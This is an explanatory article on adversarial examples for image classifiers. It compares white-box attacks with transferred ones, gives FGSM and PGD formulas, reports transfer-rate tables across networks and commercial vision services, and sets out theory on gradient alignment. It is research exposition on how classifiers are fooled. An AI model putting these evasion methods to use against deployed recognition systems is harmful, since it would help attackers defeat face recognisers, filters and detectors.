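# White-box and transferred adversarial examples: why a network fails under attacks computed on it and other networks often do not

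## What adversarial examples are and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong output. In the usual example, an attacker alters the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives it an unrelated label, often with high confidence. Images are the best-studied case, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also lists such attacks on systems that handle speech, text, video and malware.

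An attacker who can read the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can usually find such a change easily. The changed input is much less certain to fool a second network whose weights the attacker has never seen. When it does, researchers call this transfer. Transfer matters because most attacks in the literature start from the weights, which most real attackers do not have.

### Classifier, loss and budget

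A classifier is a function that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, so a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 numbers. The network's output depends on x and on its weights θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) turns the output into a single number that is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it does not. Training gradually changes θ to lower the loss on many labelled examples. Lecture notes from MIT describe an attack as nearly the same procedure with the roles of θ and x swapped, so that the attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

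The input gradient, written ∇ₓL, shows which way to change x to raise the loss. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when the corresponding number in the input increases slightly. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient quickly, with the same algorithm that training uses.

An attacker with no limit could swap the picture for another one, so every test sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it allows. A norm measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so it permits a big change to a few pixels or a tiny one to all of them. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues,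 2023) sets budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 5 for L2 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 16/255.

### One step, then many

The simplest attack uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method:

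x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every number in the input moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Toy network A takes three pixels as input and computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃. It classifies the input as "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into the probability of "cat". The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), whose true label is "cat", has a score of 0.5 and a "cat" probability of 0.62. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.47. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −(1 − 0.62) times the weights, or (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), with signs (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, which gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The score falls to −0.1, the loss rises to 0.74,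 and the network classifies the input as "dog".

No other perturbation within that budget lowers A's score further, because the one-step method is exact for a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a model with a linear score that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Deep networks are not linear, and their gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

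xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection back into the budget. For L∞, the projection clips any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The extra steps help an attacker who has the weights. On ImageNet, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured error rates of 63% to 69% for the one-step method and above 99% for an iterative one.

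### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation using the target network's own weights. The source network, on which the perturbation is computed, is therefore the same as the target network, which the input is meant to fool. NIST defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and all design choices. It explains that researchers assume the attacker knows this much in order to test a system against the worst case.

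A black-box attack is any attack made without the target's weights. The attacker can compute an adversarial example on another network and submit it to the target unchanged; this is a transferred example. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the target, read back its labels or confidence scores, and build a perturbation from those outputs alone. An attacker can also combine the two methods by using queries to train a source network that imitates the target.

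An attacker in a "black-box" experiment can still know a good deal about the target. Li and colleagues observe that most transfer experiments give the attacker the target's training data, or at least a network trained on the same dataset. Transfer rates from these experiments may overstate the success of an attacker who has to guess what the target learned from. NIST uses a separate term, "gray-box", for attackers who know part of the system, such as the architecture without the weights.

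An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen output, such as a particular other person's name from a face recogniser. In the formulas, the targeted version replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that untargeted attacks are easier because more outputs count as success. When there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are equivalent.

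### The discovery of transfer

Researchers had shown by 2004 that altered messages could get past linear spam filters. The discovery for neural networks came in 2013, when, according to NIST, two groups independently applied gradient methods to the problem. One was Battista Biggio's group, and the other was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, whose paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported that they transfer.

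Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, by the L2 norm, that would make the network classify an image x as a chosen wrong label l, without fixing a budget for r in advance. Solving this exactly is intractable for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weighting until the network's label changed to l. This worked on every image they tried. In one set of photographs, hardly visible changes made the network classify every image as "ostrich".

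"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested whether a perturbation found this way depends on one particular training run. It split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained three small networks. N1 and N2 were trained on the first half and had layers of different sizes. N3 had the same layout as N1 but was trained on the second half. Perturbations of the test images were then computed on each network, and the perturbed images were run through all three. The table gives the error rates. Size is the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Each network was wrong on about 2% of the unmodified test images.

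| Perturbation | Size | Error on N1 | Error on N2 | Error on N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on N1 | 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed on N2 | 0.06 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed on N3 | 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed on N1, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed on N2, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed on N3, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
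| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the perturbations clearly exploited something that the networks share. At their original size, though, most of them failed on networks other than the one they were computed on. This is partly because the method searches for the smallest change that works, which leaves the input only just past the source network's boundary, so it fails on a target whose boundary is slightly further away. Enlarging N1's perturbations to 0.1 raised the rate at which they fooled N2 from 26.2% to 98%. The rate also depends on which network is the source, since N2's perturbations at the original size fooled N1 only 6.25% of the time. People have cited this paper ever since as proof that adversarial examples transfer, and they do, but the rates it reports range from 5% to 98%.

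### Counting successes

An attack's success rate on a network is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal. A transfer experiment needs this rate for both the source and the target, because a low rate on the target is little evidence of poor transfer if the attack also failed on the source.

Papers differ in which inputs they count when they calculate a transfer rate. Wang and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fooled the source and Q is how many of those also fool the target. Kurakin and colleagues reported both kinds of rate for the same set-up: 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16 pixel steps, and two copies of one architecture that differed in their random starting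 weights and the order of their training examples. For the one-step method, the choice made little difference: the rate was 56% among examples that had fooled the source and 52% among all images. For an iterative targeted attack, scored on whether the target gave any wrong label, the corresponding rates were 13% and 32%.

The second gap arises because a network of this kind already misclassifies about 22% of unmodified ImageNet images. The count over all images includes those errors, which the attack did not cause and which make up most of the 32%. Kurakin and colleagues' narrower count keeps only images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so it also excludes perturbed images that fooled the target but not the source. The narrower count models an attacker who tests each example on the source and sends only those that fool it, while the count over all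 images models one who sends every perturbed image untested.

Most careful tests now first remove images that the target misclassifies without any attack. Li and colleagues use 5,000 images that every target in their benchmark classifies correctly, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 that all its source and target systems classify correctly. Li and colleagues report the targets' remaining accuracy instead of a success rate, so that others can add a new target later without choosing the images again. They also apply the target's normal resizing and cropping to each image, which many earlier tests did not do. With one simple attack, this raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%.

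The measured transfer rate also depends on whether the attack is targeted and on its perturbation budget, so a figure like "80% transfer" is nearly impossible to interpret unless both are stated. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes untargeted attacks at 16/255 as the common protocol and adds targeted runs at 16/255 and 4/255 as harder checks.

Gu and colleagues also describe a measure from Liang and others that compares transferred and white-box attacks. It divides the change that a transferred perturbation makes in the target's output by the change that a white-box perturbation makes under the same budget. A value near 1 means that the attacker did almost as well without the target's weights.

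These are all averages, and they give little help in predicting whether an attack on any single input will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared source networks that differed only in their random starting weights and measured how often they agreed on which examples would transfer. Agreement was high across all examples, mainly because many fooled no target. Among examples that fooled at least one target from at least one source, agreement was 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones.

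### Two claims that are easy to confuse

An input that fools network A may not fool network B. A network can also have adversarial examples and still resist an attacker who doesn't have its weights.

The three-pixel example shows how (a) can be true. Let network B compute 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1, again with "cat" for a positive score. B gives the original input a score of 0.3, so it agrees with A. It also gives 0.3 to the perturbed input that turned A's answer to "dog": the three changes cancel exactly. B is no sturdier than A, though. Its own one-step attack at ε = 0.1 leads to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), where B's score is −0.1 and A's is a comfortable 0.7. Each network has an adversarial example within the budget, and neither example works on the other. (The weights are a convenient extreme; networks trained on the same task usually have more in common.)

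Claim (b) is about attackers, who can try more than once. There are eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 0.1, and exactly one of them fools B. An attacker who has A and gets a single attempt will miss it, while one who can query B will find it in at most eight tries. Real images have far too many combinations for an attacker to try them all, but more efficient query methods exist, and an attacker can also collect more source networks.

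Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much an attacker gains from having many source models. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images and attacked each with two methods at 8/255, counting only images that the target had first classified correctly. With AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, white-box success averaged 99.78%, and transfer from one detector to another averaged 7.21%, which clearly illustrates claim (a). But when they counted an attack as successful if any of the other 59 detectors, with either method, had produced a version of the image that fooled the target, the success rate was 96.37%. It was still 64.48% after they excluded sources that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated training images.

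Mamede and colleagues acknowledge that those last two figures are upper bounds, because an attacker with no feedback from the target would not know which of up to 118 versions to send. This experiment therefore supports (b) well for an attacker with one arbitrary source and one attempt, but poorly for an attacker who has many sources and can see which attempt worked. The 7.21% alone cannot settle (b). As *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains, a transfer attack's success depends heavily on how similar the two networks are, so a target that resists one such attack may still be vulnerable to another.

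## How large the gap is in image classifiers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made the first extensive measurements of transfer between large image networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five were trained on ImageNet to sort photographs under 1,000 labels. They chose 100 images that every network classified correctly, computed perturbations on one network at a time, and tested the perturbed images on all five.

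The table gives each network's remaining accuracy after an untargeted attack, so a low figure means that the attack worked.

| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

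Each source network misclassified every adversarial image computed on it. The other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of those images, about 80% on average. The gap is therefore about 20 percentage points, which is not much protection.

By contrast, targeted attacks on the same networks and images rarely made another network give the attacker's chosen label. For each image, Liu and colleagues picked a label far in meaning from the true one. The source network gave that label every time, while the other networks gave it in 0% to 4% of cases. Even when the label only had to be among a network's five most likely answers, the rate did not exceed 11% for any pair of networks. Liu and colleagues got much higher rates by attacking several networks at once.

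Similarity of design explains little of the pattern in the table. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 fooled the ResNets about as often as the ResNets' perturbations fooled each other. The rate for a pair of networks also depends on which one is attacked. ResNet-152 kept 39% accuracy against perturbations computed on GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet kept only 11% against perturbations computed on ResNet-152.

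### Perturbation size

These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the scale from 0 to 255. The common limit of 16/255 keeps this size at or below 16. Random noise as strong as these perturbations made GoogLeNet misclassify a third of the images and ResNet-101 about 14%. GoogLeNet is therefore fragile in general, which may partly explain why so many perturbations transfer to it.

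Liu and colleagues also ran the untargeted attack with perturbations of only 1.2 to 1.6. It still fooled the source network on every image, but the other networks kept 84% to 100% accuracy. The average transfer rate was about 8%, compared with about 80% for the large perturbations. The white-box success rate was 100% in both cases, so reporting it alone would hide this difference.

Kurakin and colleagues found the same effect between two copies of Inception v3, another convolutional network. When they doubled the budget from 8 to 16 pixel steps, the number of examples that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second copy rose by more than 20%. At 8 steps the attack already fooled the source on nearly every image it could, so the larger budget mainly increased transfer.

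Even with larger perturbations, at a root-mean-square size of about 31, targeted attacks produced the chosen label on other networks in only 0% to 5% of cases. Moving an image further from its original label makes errors in general more likely, but each network can make a different error.

### Attacks that fool the source more often

Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks at 16 pixel steps on four networks and found that the attack that worked best on the source network did not work best on the others. The networks were two copies of Inception v3, a variant with a different activation function, and the later Inception v4. The "least likely" attack in the table is their iterative targeted attack, which aims for the label to which the source assigns the lowest probability. It again counts as a success if the network gives any wrong label.

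| Attack | Error on the source | Transfer among examples that fooled the source | Error on other networks, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights, as a model can overfit to its training data. They did not test this explanation.

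The finding looks weaker in the last column. Across all images, the one-step attack beats the basic iterative one by about 5 points on average, and by only 1 or 2 points between the two copies of Inception v3. Among only the examples that fooled the source, it leads by about 15 points. Part of that difference probably arises because the one-step attack fools its source on fewer images, presumably the easier ones. The least-likely attack transfers worst by either count, but it differs from the one-step attack in both its goal and its number of steps, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

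The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues reproduces the reversal and shows its limits. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images for attacks computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. ViT and Swin are transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate.

| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
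| One-step | Untargeted | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Plain iterative | Untargeted | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterative with momentum | Untargeted | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| L2T | Untargeted | 99.5% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% |
| OPS | Untargeted | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| SU | Targeted | 100.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| OPS | Targeted | 84.4% | 19.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 24.8% |
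| L2T | Targeted | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

The plain iterative attack fools the source network about twice as often as the one-step attack does, but it fools every other network less often. When the iterative attack adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, it fools the source and all the other networks more often than the one-step attack does. An attack can therefore be very effective on its source without transferring badly.

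### The attacker's goal

Targeted transfer was rare in 2016 but is now more common. L2T computes gradients on transformed versions of the image. With a single source network, it makes VGG-16 output the chosen label 80.5% of the time and ViT 41.5% of the time. SU's results are closer to those from 2016, with 100% success on the source network and less than 7% on the other networks in the table.

Success still depends heavily on the attack's goal. OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the table, fools ViT on 90.6% of images but produces a chosen label on only 13.0%. L2T's success rate falls much less when it has to produce a chosen label, although the comparison somewhat understates the drop because Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones 10. OPS beats L2T on every network in the untargeted test but loses to it on all of these networks in the targeted one,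 so an untargeted benchmark is a poor guide for choosing a targeted attack.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

With the plain iterative attack, perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 about five times as often as they fool ViT. With OPS, the two rates are within 9 percentage points of each other. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers is real, but its size depends heavily on the attack, which matters for any defence that relies on poor transfer between them.

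Wang and colleagues generated most of their examples on ResNet-50, while Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used five source networks in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They tested six untargeted attacks designed for transfer against eleven target networks, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows some of the results for their own attack, which computes gradients on stretched and tilted copies of the image. White-box results are in italics.

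| Source | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.6% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 69.1% | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 92.0% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 81.6% | 86.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.3% | *100%* | 96.6% | 70.1% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| Inception v3 | 87.6% | 95.9% | *99.5%* | 61.0% | 71.4% | 83.1% |
| ViT | 80.4% | 88.4% | 84.0% | *98.6%* | 89.3% | 89.2% |

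The first three targets are convolutional networks and the last three are transformers. Perturbations computed on a convolutional network transfer very well to other convolutional networks and noticeably less well to ViT. The drop is smaller for perturbations computed on ViT, which fool the convolutional targets 80% to 88% of the time and the other transformers about 89% of the time. Across all six attacks, ResNet-18's perturbations fooled ViT 46% to 69% of the time, while ViT's fooled the convolutional targets 72% to 88% of the time.

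A bigger source network is not always better. ResNet-18 did better than ResNet-101 against all three convolutional targets in the table, but ResNet-101 did slightly better against ViT.

Sharing a design does not guarantee transfer either. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, one attack built for transformers and computed on ViT fooled ViT on 99.9% of images and VGG-16 on 87.0%, but it fooled Swin, another transformer, on only 8.4%. A second attack built for transformers, also computed on ViT, fooled Swin on 81.6%, so the transfer rate depends on the attack as well as on the pair of networks.

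The two benchmarks give different results for OPS. Wang and colleagues report 90.6% on ViT from ResNet-50, whereas Liu, Ye and colleagues' best OPS result on ViT is 72.9%, from ResNet-101. The second group limited every attack to 21 transformed copies of the image per step, and found that more copies generally raised success. That limit may account for much of the difference. An attacker working offline can use as many copies as the hardware allows.

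### Commercial image services

The networks in these benchmarks are public, and all were trained on the same ImageNet categories. A commercial service is a harder target because its training data, design and list of labels are unknown. Liu and colleagues sent Clarifai, a company that labels images, the 100 targeted examples they had computed on VGG-16. The service gave 57% of them labels unrelated to their true content, which counts as success for an untargeted attack, but only 2% got labels close to the chosen one, as a targeted attack requires. The researchers judged this by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

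Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on four services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They combined various source networks and training methods with nine white-box attacks to make 180 set-ups, and used each one to perturb 200 images from ten ImageNet classes.

Scoring the answers was difficult, because a service may return "sports" and "sphere" for a picture of a baseball. Mao and colleagues therefore compiled a list of acceptable labels for each class on each service and ignored answers below a confidence threshold. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label for its true class remained, and as matched if the service returned an acceptable label for the wrong class the source network had given. The table gives averages over the set-ups with ResNet sources.

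| Service | Misclassified | Matched the source's wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These averages describe an attacker who picks a set-up at random. In a second task, three of the services had to tell men from women in photographs, and the average rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the direction of the error. Mao and colleagues chose the classes and the lists of acceptable labels themselves, so they warn against using the figures to rank the services.

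The two measures are too different for the matching rates to count against Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer, though Mao and colleagues present them as evidence against it. Liu and colleagues chose labels far from the truth and required the target network to rank the chosen label first. Mao and colleagues accepted whatever wrong class the source had produced, even in an untargeted attack, and counted a match when that class appeared anywhere among the service's confident answers, including alongside the correct one. They also matched labels loosely. The slides for their paper give "Van" and "Car" as acceptable labels for "engine". An attack with a 10% matching rate could easily have a much lower success rate on Liu and colleagues' stricter measure.

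The one-step method caused misclassification about 12 percentage points more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that is very effective on its source network. This resembles Kurakin and colleagues' result, but the one-step method may have caused more errors largely because its perturbations were bigger. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, and Mao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between a perturbation's L2 size and the misclassification rate.

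These figures are now mainly of historical interest. None of the nine attacks was designed to transfer between networks, and attacks designed to do so have since raised the success rate on ViT from 7.5% to 90.6% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. It is less clear how much of this improvement extends to commercial services. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack designed for transfer outperformed its rivals on Baidu's service as well as on public networks, which suggests that at least some of the improvement extends to such services.

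### Predicting whether one example will transfer

Ziv Katzir and Yuval Elovici argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that an average transfer rate is of little use to an attacker who must not fail. Their example is someone who alters their appearance to get past an airport's face recogniser. An 80% chance of success would still leave a 20% chance of detection, so this person needs to know whether their specific disguise will fool that system.

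Katzir and Elovici argue that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems, because nobody without the target's weights can predict whether a single example will transfer. An example transfers if it lies on the wrong side of the target's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's answer changes. They reason that the position of this boundary depends on the training data, the training algorithm and the random initial weights, and that an attacker might learn the first two but cannot learn the third.

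In one experiment, the attacker had everything except the targets' weights. One source network and 100 target networks were trained on handwritten digits, with the same design and data but different random starting weights. The attacker computed 100 adversarial examples on the source for each of 1,000 images. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets and made only 2% give the same wrong label as the source. With a larger network and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the averages were 36% and 23%. Very few of the digit images had examples that fooled 80% or more of the targets.

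A further experiment tested the digit examples on 100 random forests, which are classifiers built from many decision trees. An average example fooled 74% of the forests, compared with 8% of networks with the same design as the source. The correlation between an example's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24, so an attacker who does not know what kind of system the target is would learn little from testing examples on the wrong kind.

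Larger perturbations transfer more often on average, but enlarging a particular one can make it stop transferring. Liu and colleagues moved one image steadily further along VGG-16's gradient and checked ResNet-152's prediction at each distance. The prediction alternated between correct and wrong, and the distances at which it was wrong formed four separate intervals.

The claim that prediction is practically impossible goes further than this evidence, though. In the digit experiment, the share of targets that an example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all examples, but only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. Most of the variation therefore came from the choice of image. An attacker who can choose the image could train some networks locally, find the images whose examples fool nearly all of them, and use only those. The traveller at the airport could not do this, because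 the image has to show the traveller's own face. The method would also work less well on CIFAR-10, where the corresponding standard deviations were 0.45 and 0.19.

Katzir and Elovici's attack also makes transfer look less predictable than it often is. It produces examples very close to the source network's decision boundary, so they fail easily on other networks, as Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations did. An attacker who wants transfer would use the rest of the perturbation budget to push the image well past the boundary. Katzir and Elovici's experiments do not show how predictable transfer would be for such images.

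The objection also weakens as the transfer rate rises. If 50% of examples transfer, the average doesn't help an attacker predict whether a particular one will. If 98.8% transfer, as with OPS from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, an attacker who assumes that every example will work is wrong about 1 time in 80. That error rate applies only to targets that resemble the ones tested, and the attacker can't be sure that an unknown commercial system does. The objection is therefore still strong for someone who has a single attempt at such a system and needs a specific label from it. It is weak for a spammer, who can send thousands of altered images and only needs a fair number of them to get through.

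## Why an attack works on its own network and how much carries over

Whether a perturbation computed on one network also works on another depends largely on how closely the two networks' gradients align. A step along the first network's gradient strongly affects the second only if the second network's gradient points in roughly the same direction or the step is large.

### Many tiny changes add up

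Take a linear score s = w · x + b, in which every input number xᵢ has its own weight wᵢ. An attacker who moves each number by ε in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each change can be small because the total effect grows with the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and the attacker changes each input by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score changes by 0.59. Random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels out. If the weights are all about equally large, the noise typically changes the score by about 0.0015, smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388.

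Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that this is why deep networks are so easy to attack. They suspected that a deep network, though not linear overall, is close to linear over large regions around an input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) restates the argument with straight-line distance. For most inputs with d numbers and a length of √d, a linear score with no constant term is about as large as ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. Moving the input a distance of 1 along w changes the score by exactly ‖w‖, so a step of length about 1 is enough to flip the score's sign. For the colour picture, a distance of 1 is about 0.26% of the input's length.

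"Most inputs" here means most points on a sphere, and photographs are not typical of those points. When a network is very confident about an image, its score also starts further from zero, so the attack must take a proportionally longer step. The argument therefore explains why the necessary change is small compared with the image, but it doesn't give the exact distance.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

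Another explanation relies on the distribution of the inputs rather than on the network. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of them lie close to any boundary that cuts the sphere into two sizeable parts, so every classifier with such a boundary has adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu object that this does not explain why a single gradient step finds them. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that the interesting cases are those in which some classifier resists adversarial changes, since people recognise photographs without being fooled by them.

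Daniely and Schacham proved a result that holds for any distribution of inputs. They considered networks whose weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, as they usually are before training. Each layer is much narrower than the one before, and the ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For almost all such networks and almost every input x of dimension d, following the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

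The proof compares the size of the output with the length of its gradient. When the input has length √d, the output is very unlikely to exceed about √(log d). Daniely and Schacham show that the gradient's length stays above a fixed constant everywhere within a comparable distance of the input, because only a few neurons switch off over such a short path and the rest still carry the signal. Following the gradient downhill therefore brings the output to zero within such a distance.

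Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough. For an input of length √d, the output and gradient of a random two-layer network both have a size of about 1, and the gradient changes at a rate of only about 1/√d, again ignoring logarithms. The network is therefore practically linear over any distance much shorter than √d, and a gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the output. The function may be very complicated further away, but the attack doesn't depend on its behavior there.

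Later proofs relaxed the conditions on the network's shape. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width, which had left open the possibility that extremely wide networks were safer. They did this by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction.

| Result | Layers | Width | Activation |
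|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | Smooth or ReLU |
| *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* | Any fixed number | No layer wider than a fixed power of another | ReLU |
| Montanari and Wu | Two or more | Any, as long as it grows with d | Almost any continuous function |

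All four results concern random weights, and training changes the weights. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 proof for trained two-layer networks, but it applies only when there are at most about √d training examples. That limit is 388 for a colour picture, while ImageNet has over a million training examples. A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham is more encouraging. They trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with inputs scaled so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original.

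Training can also help a network resist one-step attacks. Bubeck and colleagues point to adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. Networks trained this way on one-step attacks resisted them somewhat but still failed against attacks with several steps.

The proofs do not cover transfer directly, but they imply that very little should occur between random networks. Montanari and Wu show that a random two-layer network's gradient points in a nearly random direction determined by that network's weights. Two networks drawn independently therefore have almost perpendicular gradients, and a perturbation computed on one should affect the other about as much as noise does. Even the "universal" perturbation described by Bubeck and colleagues, a single direction that works for many inputs, is a sum of one network's weights. When perturbations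 transfer between trained networks of this kind, the common direction must have come from training.

### What a second network feels

Two linear scorers, A and B, show how much of an attack carries over. Each has a weight vector of length 2 and gives the input a score of 1, which is its margin, the amount by which the score must fall before the label changes. The cosine of the angle between their weight vectors is 0.1. An attacker moves the input a distance ε in the direction that lowers A's score fastest:

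A's score = 1 − 2ε

B's score = 1 − 2 × 0.1 × ε = 1 − 0.2ε

The attack computed on A flips A's label at ε = 0.5 but B's only at ε = 5. At ε = 1, it lowers A's score to −1 and leaves B's at 0.8. B is just as fragile as A, since an attack computed on B would flip its label at ε = 0.5 too.

The toy networks in the three-pixel example were an extreme case of this. Their weights, (2, −3, 1) and (2, 1, −1), are perpendicular, so an attack computed on one had no effect on the other.

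Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this into a general account that also applies, approximately, to networks that aren't linear. Write g_S and g_T for the gradients of the source's and target's losses at the same input x. If a perturbation δ is small, the target's loss rises by about δ · g_T. The attacker, who can see only the source, picks the δ of length ε that raises the source's loss most, which is ε g_S/‖g_S‖. Substituting this gives

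increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g_T‖ × cos(g_S, g_T)

In a white-box attack the source and target gradients are the same, so their cosine is 1 and the loss increases by ε‖g_T‖. The gradient alignment, cos(g_S, g_T), is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that a transferred perturbation achieves. Within the linear approximation, this is exact for the L2 norm. For the L∞ norm the fraction is slightly different, but it still measures how well the direction computed on the source works on the target.

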